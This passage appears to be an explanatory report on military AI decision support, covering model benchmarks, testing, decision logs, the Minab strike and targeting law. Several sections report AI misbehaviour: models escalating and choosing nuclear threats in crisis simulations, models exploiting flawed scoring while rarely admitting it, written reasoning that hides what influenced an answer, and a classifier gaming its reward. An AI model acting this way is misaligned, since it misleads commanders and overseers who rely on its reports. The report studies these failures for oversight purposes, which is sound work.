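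Twenty recent models took the test. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, success depended on how much the documents gave away:

- 58% for requirements whose answer stood in a single document
- 49% for those that combined facts from several documents
- 33% for judgements that the model had to infer

About six in ten failures were omissions, which are harder for an officer to notice than false sentences because there is nothing in the brief to check against a source. The briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain attribution as a confirmed fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of these mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but ranked only fifth for completeness, so a commander who cares more about one kind of failure than the other would need both scores. Claude Fable 5.1's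 content filter cut off nine briefs in two of the ten crises, which a staff that depends on the model would also have to count as unreliability.

The benchmark doesn't include briefs written by people, so it can't show whether human staffs would score better than 62%. The grading standard is also somewhat imprecise, since four professional planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model did the main grading, and its grades matched the planners' majority view at least as well as the planners' grades matched one another.

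In the field, a model may have to run on small hardware with incomplete reports. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, added contradictory reports, and compressed some models to 4 bits per weight, as a tablet might require. Missing information, compression, complex terrain and very unequal forces all made performance much worse. Small models designed for field devices broke legal limits at rates approaching 70%, while the best commercial models generally complied. Asking models to write out their reasoning first reduced the violations. A good result from a large model in a data centre therefore doesn't show that a compressed model will perform as well on a soldier's tablet.

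*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models' legal and doctrinal knowledge more directly, with 519 prompts based on the law of war and other US military rules. The models varied substantially in how well they followed these rules, so an army can't assume that one model will comply because another does.

### Language models in a crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Those models are now obsolete, and results from newer tests are more mixed.

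*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of them, also measured consistency. It used 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and varied the country that the model was advising. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the model could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses.

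All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might produce a different recommendation. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows random variation in wording. A stricter setting would probably raise the agreement, but it wouldn't improve the repeated answer. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, chose no escalation more often than any other model. It also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

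The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The country being advised mattered more than the wording of the question. The average rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. They also have no expert answers for comparison, so the study measures how much the recommendations vary but can't establish which are wrong.

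In longer simulations, models escalated further. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. No model accommodated the other side or withdrew, even when losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

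Deadlines reversed the ranking of two models. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a time limit but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 75%. These percentages come from a handful of games per model, and the set-up rewarded winning, which a staff officer asking for advice may not do. Still, the reversal is a good reason to include time pressure in any test of a model meant for crises, because a trial without deadlines could select the wrong one. Developers have since released newer versions of most of the models in both studies, and these may not show the same tendencies.

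### Who tests, and by what standard

The National Academies describe two rounds of testing. Developers first test the model on data kept out of its training. Operational testers then check the whole system in realistic conditions, where weather and terrain may reveal a need for retraining. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the second round for major weapons and has a specific duty to assess autonomous and semi-autonomous ones. The directive that sets out this duty doesn't cover decision-support software, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

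Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has halved the test office's staff, according to a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, cited by Tom's Hardware. His AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing requirements as possible "blockers", which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The staff cut doesn't show that any particular system went untested, but a smaller office can supervise fewer trials, and 3,000 are still needed.

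The rules for buying software cover testing better than they cover what comes after it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical programmes through the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. One programme combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other was an ordinary flight planner, included to separate problems specific to AI from those of software in general.

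For the flight planner, the existing rules were generally sufficient. For the targeting programme, Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on testing as explicit, but only because they counted supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office. A team that overlooks this advice might test the model like ordinary software and expect the same result to hold in all conditions. Lugo and Davis rated the guidance in four other areas as partial: data, security and traceability, maintenance, and human oversight. The maintenance rules call for monitoring but set no standard for detecting distribution shift and no threshold for retraining. A team could therefore treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the performance checks it needs.

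Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI programmes, whose plans would have to state in advance what triggers retraining, a return to the previous version or a new authorization. One of the two authors did all the ratings, and both programmes are fictional, so the study is evidence about the written rules. A capable programme office may well fill the gaps in those rules.

The Army is still looking for some of the basic methods for testing AI reliability. In March 2026 its Armaments Center asked companies and researchers for ways to certify that datasets are complete, and for a new acceptance standard for AI that testers can't trace from a requirement through the source code to a function (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance*, 2026). A dataset can only be complete for a stated use, since no collection of pictures covers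 every kind of weather and every modified vehicle. The Army will accept proposals until March 2031, so this is a research programme, and buyers can't rely on a finished standard yet.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways urge the Pentagon to fund more testing now, before it completes the model-assessment framework that Congress requires by June 2027. They want simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation. They also warn that a model can do well on the wrong measure. For example, if its training rewards confirmed targets, it may learn to propose low-value targets that are easy to confirm, and so achieve high precision while missing higher-value targets such as launchers.

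### The case for testing in use

Supporters of fast fielding can cite the same statistics as its critics. If a test is valid only when its cases come from real conditions, then no training ground can replace deployment. Nobody had a large set of pictures of turretless tanks in Ukrainian snow before the war. Probasco credits Maven's progress to repeated exercises in which front-line soldiers and technology companies developed the system together. In Somalia, the team could fix the display only by working beside the people who had rejected it.

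Delay also leaves older methods in use, and they fail too. Manson recalls that in Afghanistan in 2001, a device used to call in a strike ran out of battery. When it restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans using the device.

Field use tests a system only if someone records its errors, which is difficult in war. A strike may destroy the evidence needed to identify the vehicle it hit. A launcher the model misses leaves no entry in the system, so staff can estimate precision from the alerts they check, but not recall. Besides halving the test office, Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to the Brennan Center, leaving fewer people to investigate mistakes.

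One compromise is to run a new model alongside the existing process for some weeks without acting on its output. Analysts check a random sample of everything the drone filmed, including objects the model ignored. This measures recall under real conditions without risking a strike based on a bad recommendation from the model, but the checks take up analysts' time, which the software was supposed to save.

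How much testing an army can skip depends on what a mistake would hit. People in the programme told Manson that the US military would take more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. That argument is weaker near a coast, where there are ferries and fishing boats. On the open ocean, a navy might reasonably field a ship detector after 300 trials without an error, which is enough to support an error rate below one in 100. At the bridge, the same evidence would leave open the possibility of up to one wrong label in every 100 vehicles on a road that civilians use.

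## What traceability would require

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model, rules and people produced an output and a decision. If the officer at the bridge approves a strike and the vehicle turns out to be a crane lorry, someone will need that record to work out how it happened. The Pentagon and NATO have both promised traceability, though they define it less precisely.

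### The promises of 2020 and 2021

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under one of them, "traceable", relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, has a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review procedures and of checks by NATO or its members.

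The Pentagon's wording mainly covers what staff know and how developers document their work. NATO's adds explainability, the ability to give a person an understandable and true account of why a model produced an output. It doesn't specify who has to understand that account. Both texts leave the standard open by using "appropriate" or "appropriately". Neither expressly requires anyone to record individual recommendations and how officers responded to them.

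Both principles appear to still apply in late 2026. NATO kept its principles when it revised its strategy in 2024. No public order seems to have repealed the Pentagon's, although its January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) treat the American and NATO guidance as current, but argue that such principles matter only if engineers build them into the system.

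### Documents, records and explanations

People use "traceability" for three different demands. In the bridge example, an investigator might ask:

- What pictures did the developers train the classifier on, and who tested it? The answer is in documents about how the system was built.
- What was on the officer's screen, and who approved the strike? Only a record made at the time can answer this.
- Why did the classifier choose "launcher" over "crane lorry"? This calls for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

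An army can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The Army's NGC2 prototype, for example, kept no user logs, so even perfect design documents could not have shown who had opened which file.

The Pentagon's most concrete recent rule requires software teams to record in their design documents the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* reports (Harper, 2026). The rule is part of the September 2026 instruction on software development, which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed on 31 August. The record becomes part of the software's evidence package, much like the bill of materials. Developers remain accountable for code that an AI tool wrote, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. MeriTalk adds that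 approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

If a language model wrote the code that converts the drone's position into map coordinates, this rule would let investigators find out which model and version it was. It doesn't require the finished application to record which classifier labelled a particular vehicle. The instruction also requires Pentagon bodies to continuously monitor the performance of AI systems in operation. That could reveal that a classifier is getting worse, but its average performance can't explain an individual output.

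### A record for the vehicle near the bridge

A usable decision record would cover every step from the camera to the officer's answer. The table fills one in with invented values.

| Field | Entry in the bridge example | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | Drone clip, radio intercept and the local source's message, each with its hash | Whether the files on hand are the ones the software used |
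| Sensor time and place | 14:02, with the drone's position, height and camera angle | Whether the coordinates match the vehicle in the picture |
| Models and software | Classifier 7.3 and the hash of its file, alert threshold 0.8, versions of the language model and map program | Whether an altered or outdated model was running |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | The full text the language model received, and all 14 documents the search found | Whether the text held a planted instruction, and whether the patrol's report reached the model |
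| Output and confidence | "Launcher" 0.88, "crane lorry" 0.07, and the exact paragraph | What the models produced, before anyone edited it |
| Screen | Cropped image, paragraph and suggested weapon, shown from 14:07:40; intercept not opened | What the officer could have known |
| Decision | Approved by the duty officer, logged in with a personal key card, at 14:08:35 | Who decided, and how quickly |
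| Other evidence | Radio call to the brigade, unanswered; no second drone pass | Whether the officer relied on anything besides the software |

The record has to contain the paragraph itself, because the language model may write a different one if it runs again. The models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark often changed their answers in this way.

The screen is probably the easiest field to forget. A database can show that the patrol's report was in the system at 14:07, but not that the officer saw it. The audit layer that Wei and Shu propose would log the model, its version, the prompts, the rules that were triggered, human interventions and the outcome, but their list doesn't mention the display. The table lacks the outcome because nobody knows it at 14:08, so someone would have to record later what the strike hit. Their proposal is conceptual and isn't supported by experiments.

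The system also needs to record the proposals that officers reject. Otherwise, nobody can work out how often officers refuse or whether they were right to. The army also has to keep a sample of the original footage so that analysts can look for launchers the model missed.

### Tamper-evident logs

An officer who regrets an approval, or an intruder covering their tracks, may want to change the record afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking every record to the one before it:

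h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. H is a hash function, like the one that fingerprints a model file before signing, and h_i is the fingerprint stored with that record. Since h_i depends on the previous fingerprint, it depends on every earlier record too.

Suppose the approval is record 41 and the log has reached record 60. If an intruder changes the time of approval by a minute, the stored fingerprint of record 41 no longer matches. The intruder can replace it, but must then replace the fingerprint of every later record too. A computer can recompute all 20 in far less than a second, so the chain alone doesn't stop anyone who controls the server. Giving copies of the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as another headquarters or an inspector, protects the log. If the log sends out a copy every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite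 at most the last ten minutes without being detected, unless the other party helps.

The outside holder doesn't need to see any secrets. A fingerprint from SHA-256, a common hash function, is 32 bytes long and can't be turned back into the record. Short records need random data added before hashing, since an outsider could otherwise guess "approved" or "rejected" and compare the fingerprints. If the software arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead of a single chain, an inspector could use about 20 of them to verify that the bridge record belongs to a log of a million, without reading the other records.

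None of this proves that any log entry is true. If the enemy altered the drone's coordinates before they reached the log, the log will preserve the wrong coordinates. It will also lack anything that nobody logged, such as a telephone call in which a superior told the officer to hurry. The key card entry identifies the card but doesn't prove who used it.

### Why a complete record doesn't explain the output

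If the record is complete and unaltered, an investigator can load classifier 7.3, give it the same picture and get 0.88 again. The software could also list every multiplication it performed. But that list might contain billions of steps, and none of them would be a reason for the result, such as that the classifier mistook a folded crane arm for a launch rail.

The record does make experiments possible. The investigator can cover the crane arm in the picture and run the classifier again. If the score drops from 0.88 to 0.30, the arm probably mattered. Part of the drop may come from the black rectangle itself, which is unusual in a photograph, so a careful tester would also cover an equal area elsewhere on the vehicle. The investigator can test the language model the same way, by regenerating the paragraph without the day-old message.

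An officer with a minute to decide has no time for this, so developers offer ready-made explanations, usually a coloured map over the image or a few sentences of reasoning from the language model.

### Testing heat maps and written reasoning

A heat map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most for a label. In the simplest version, the software calculates how much the "launcher" score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect.

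In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several such methods by replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change drastically. Some maps did, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely reacted to changes in the higher layers and behaved much like programs that trace edges. With such a map, an officer could see a crisp outline of the vehicle even if the model had learned nothing about vehicles. The fault is in the methods, although the test used ordinary image collections rather than drone footage.

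Even a map that passes the test shows only where in the image the model responded. The same highlighted patch over the crane arm would fit "launcher" and "crane lorry" equally well.

A model's written reasoning gives grounds for its answer but can omit something that influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that the reasoning is honest.

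The team also trained models on tasks with flawed scoring that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The best models do better in tests without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way 13% of the time, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The research organisation METR also found in 2025 that models nearly always disclosed that they had used a hint if it was too complicated to use without written working.

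Together, these results indicate that written reasoning is more dependable for a long calculation than for a simple nudge. The planted note in the bridge example is a simple nudge. The model can drop the patrol's report because of that one sentence and then justify its paragraph with the image and the intercept.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. In 2025, Anthropic's Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead produced an explanation based on carrying the one. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is a research tool and would not help an officer who has only a minute. All of these models have since been replaced,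 and an army would have to repeat the tests on the version it uses.

### The Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the most important public case for judging what records can do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. There is no final count, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a figure of at least 175.

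The best-supported facts are about the site, because anyone can check them in commercial satellite images. By 2017, the school and the neighbouring naval base had walls between them and separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

The evidence for American responsibility is also strong. A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people, examined images and video, and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces carried out the strike (The Times of Israel, *UN mission*). This standard is lower than proof in a criminal trial. The mission also concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself, which rules out a stray shot at the base (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that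 the US was responsible (Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times). The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the White House and State Department reject the UN report. The legal scholar Gabor Rona thinks the mission's finding of war crimes needed more support (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

Events inside the US military are less certain because the evidence comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. In their account, the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data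 supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The officials also described a rushed process. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staffs had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

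### Data, software or people

The stale classification is the least disputed cause. UN investigators hold the US responsible for failing to update its databases and verify the building, which they say "went beyond mere negligence". The software's contribution is less clear. The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

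Both accounts could be true. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users often expect more of such tools than the contracts provide for. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone had promised one before February.

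The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school on its own. Admiral Cooper maintains that people kept final authority over what to strike and when. But the officials say only that the site "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which leaves open whether an algorithm ranked it, a planner picked it, or both.

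Each of these open points corresponds to a record that the Pentagon may well have.

| Open question | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Why did the database still list the site as military? | Every change to its entry, the date of the last review and the images the reviewer used |
| What became of the analyst's note from 2019? | The note, its recipients and a log of who opened it |
| Did an algorithm or a planner put the site on the first-day list? | Maven's log of the request, the model versions, the ranking and any manual changes |
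| Could staff see how old the classification was? | A copy of the screen as reviewers saw it |
| Why did staff expect Maven to flag old data? | Training material, the contract, and messages between staff and Palantir's employees |
| Who checked the building, and how carefully? | The images each reviewer opened, with times and names |

Even a very good decision record would not lead an investigator to the 2019 note. An investigator who traced the recommendation back to its sources would find only the outdated database entry, because the note was in an unconnected system. To find the note, someone would have to search for information that should have been available for the decision but wasn't.

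A log like the one for the bridge would also have preserved the false classification. Preventing the strike would have required showing the classification's age on screen to a reviewer who had time to look at a recent image.

The Pentagon's investigation began in March, and the officials said that by September it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections at the earliest, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A separate intelligence review tied to the strike was also delayed, according to a CNN report carried by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 22 November, Antipov wrote that the causes had still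 not been named.

The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give Congress the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Because the deadline starts only at completion, it would give Congress little leverage if the investigation never officially ended. A report given to a committee also might not become public. Under the 2020 principle, "relevant personnel" should understand AI systems, but that group doesn't include the families in Minab.

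### Storage and broken links

Storage is the weakest objection to detailed records. Whitworth gave a rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour for Maven. If each were saved with 45 seconds of video at 5 megabits per second, each clip would take up about 28 megabytes and the total would be roughly 675 gigabytes a day, which a data centre can easily store.

A unit in the field can't easily send its files to headquarters. Over a radio link that carries 100 kilobits per second, one clip would take about 38 minutes, and the enemy may be jamming the link. The clip's fingerprint takes a few milliseconds. A tablet can therefore keep its own chain of records, send the fingerprints whenever it gets a connection, and hand over the files at the end of the patrol. If the tablet is destroyed first, the files are lost and headquarters can prove only that they existed. Clocks on separate devices also drift apart,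 so investigators may struggle to tell whether a warning arrived before or after an approval.

### Secrecy, spies and vendors

A full record of the bridge decision would contain the local source's message, the quality of the drone's camera, the fact that the army can intercept a certain radio, and the officer's name. Few people have clearance for all of that. Storing the parts separately and replacing the source's name with a code lowers the risk of disclosure, but it also slows investigations and makes it easier for the army to withhold awkward parts.

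A central store of such records would be a valuable target for spies. An enemy who read it would learn which vehicles the classifier had missed, and so which camouflage works, as well as how much evidence officers demand and who the informants are. The army can encrypt each record so that only investigators hold the key, and let the applications add entries but not read old ones. It could also keep less, since most film of empty road will never matter. Someone outside the unit whose decisions the film would document should then decide what to delete.

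Even if a vendor keeps its model's weights secret, the army can create much of the decision record by logging the model's inputs and outputs. Traceability is harder when the model runs on the vendor's servers. Wei and Shu describe how a vendor can update such a model or its safety filters, so that the same request is handled differently the next week. If the army sees only the vendor's documentation, it may never learn why the model withheld or changed an output. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around the model, including the logs, treat the model as a replaceable part, and control when a new version goes into use.

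That arrangement preserves the record but doesn't ensure that investigators can rerun the system. To repeat the bridge experiment a year later, they need the old version in working order, so the contract must require the vendor to keep it or deposit a copy. Wei and Shu illustrate the difficulty in their own paper, where they withhold the internal methods of their recommended design because they consider them trade secrets.

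### People's reasoning is poorly recorded too

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that nobody expects a human analyst to provide a record of their brain activity. Before the software was introduced, an officer might have approved the same strike after a conversation over a map and recorded it in one line of a notebook. Even a partial log of files, versions and times gives an investigator more evidence than that.

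People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. In an experiment published in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for choices they had not made. The sentence an officer types under "reason for approval" therefore deserves some of the same caution as a language model's written reasoning.

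Recording can make this worse, because an officer who knows that lawyers may read the entry will be tempted to pick a stock phrase from a menu and settle anything doubtful by telephone. A unit can reduce that temptation by using most records for training and repair, though it can't promise immunity after a strike like Minab. A short entry typed before the weapon is released is better evidence than a long one written the next day, because the officer doesn't yet know what the strike will hit.

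## What laws, policies and contracts require of the human decision-maker

In the invented record, the officer approved the strike near the bridge 55 seconds after the proposal appeared on the screen, without opening the intercept. Whether that was lawful depends on what the officer could have checked in the time available. Governments disagree about whether the law required an officer there at all.

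### What Article 57 asks of planners and commanders

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify a target. If destroying either of two launchers would bring a similar military advantage, they have to choose the one whose destruction would endanger fewer civilians. Britain, Germany, Russia and China are parties to the protocol.

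Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An officer who sees a launcher about to fire may have a minute to check the target, while a planner listing fixed buildings for a possible war may have months. At the bridge, waiting for a second drone pass might have let a real launcher escape, so skipping it could be defensible. Failing to open the intercept is much harder to defend, because it was one click away.

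Better software can raise this standard, because a staff that has a check that takes seconds can hardly claim that running it wasn't feasible. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic check of proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

Governments broadly agree that these duties bind people and not machines, but they disagree about how far in advance a person may decide. Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over a valley for two hours and attack any rocket launcher it recognises. The US Defense Department's law of war manual is permissive. It doesn't require the weapon to make legal judgements, and the commander can make them before launch by learning enough about the valley. On a stricter reading, nobody can weigh the harm to civilians without knowing which launcher the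 drone will attack and who is standing next to it.

The duty to cancel an attack once a mistake becomes apparent supports the stricter reading, because a mistake may go unnoticed if nobody is watching the drone. Defenders of the permissive reading can answer that the article doesn't require constant observation and that the drone's software could cancel the attack. Governments wrote the article in the 1970s with pilots and gunners in mind, and its wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

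The disagreement matters less for decision support, because a person makes the decision and Article 57 applies to that person in full. The article also applies to people who plan attacks, and these may include others besides the officer using the system. A staff member who set the alert threshold at 0.8, or who left a ten-year-old entry in the target database, has arguably helped to plan every attack that relied on that threshold or entry.

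Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare before they adopt it. A program that proposes targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but lawyers disagree about whether relying on one counts as a new method of warfare. If it does, a state would have to review the program before its army uses it.

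### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

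Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions of the directive because neither makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that this was a matter of style and not an intentional change. The vagueness of "appropriate" has larger consequences because it allows the military to count a commander's decision to send a drone over a valley as sufficient judgment, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target.

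It does require a good deal of work before such a drone enters service:

1. Three senior officials approve the project before formal development. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Lawyers review whether the weapon complies with the law of war and all other applicable law.
3. Testers try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The drone has to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator.
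4. Designers give it controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
5. Senior officials approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research.

The weapon may need both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. Retraining a classifier requires a new senior review only if the change takes the weapon outside what the officials approved.

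Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals but must still meet the other requirements. Pentagon procurement rules are supposed to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt.

| Arrangement | Does the directive apply? | Senior approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A drone searches a valley and attacks any launcher it recognises | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Required |
| An operator selects a target and a loitering munition can strike only that target | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Not required |
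| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while an operator watches | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | Not required, since it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Headquarters software proposes a vehicle and an officer orders a strike | Not to the software | Not required |

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the headquarters software. Its glossary lists cueing potential targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's rules on testing and controls would therefore apply to the bridge classifier if it were part of an armed drone's weapon system, but not if it did the same job on a headquarters server.

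In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that officials still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although software increasingly combines the sensor feeds and assigns the targets. They would extend the usual definition of an autonomous weapon to software. Read literally, that definition would still exclude Maven as long as a person approves each strike. But they also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven. They would need to settle which reading they intend before their proposal could close the gap.

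### The guidelines that do cover decision support

In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, based on its ethical principles. The tenets cover oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. They are softer than the directive but broader, because they apply to decision-support tools as well as weapons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026 that indicates how closely programmes follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. The auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to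 follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten answers can't represent 300 projects, and some of those ten projects were at an early stage. The memo's legal status is a more general weakness. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that it is not a department instruction, although officials understood they should follow it. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. So a team building a targeting application may have nobody to ask what "appropriate" human judgment means for its users.

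### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint doctrine sets out how US forces plan and conduct operations. Commanders normally have to follow it but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The Joint Staff approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not publicly available, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Most of what is known about the revision comes from Bloomberg's report.

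A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from current practice, in which a human starts each action (human in the loop), to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require" completely autonomous systems. These passages concern the future and do not themselves authorise any such system.

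The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions influenced by AI, but doesn't supply them. It leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. A commander could therefore be responsible for an action that software started while a subordinate only monitored it.

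A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine if the AI starts only less critical actions, such as sending a drone for a second look at the bridge. But the statement does not specify who decides what counts as critical.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

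The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

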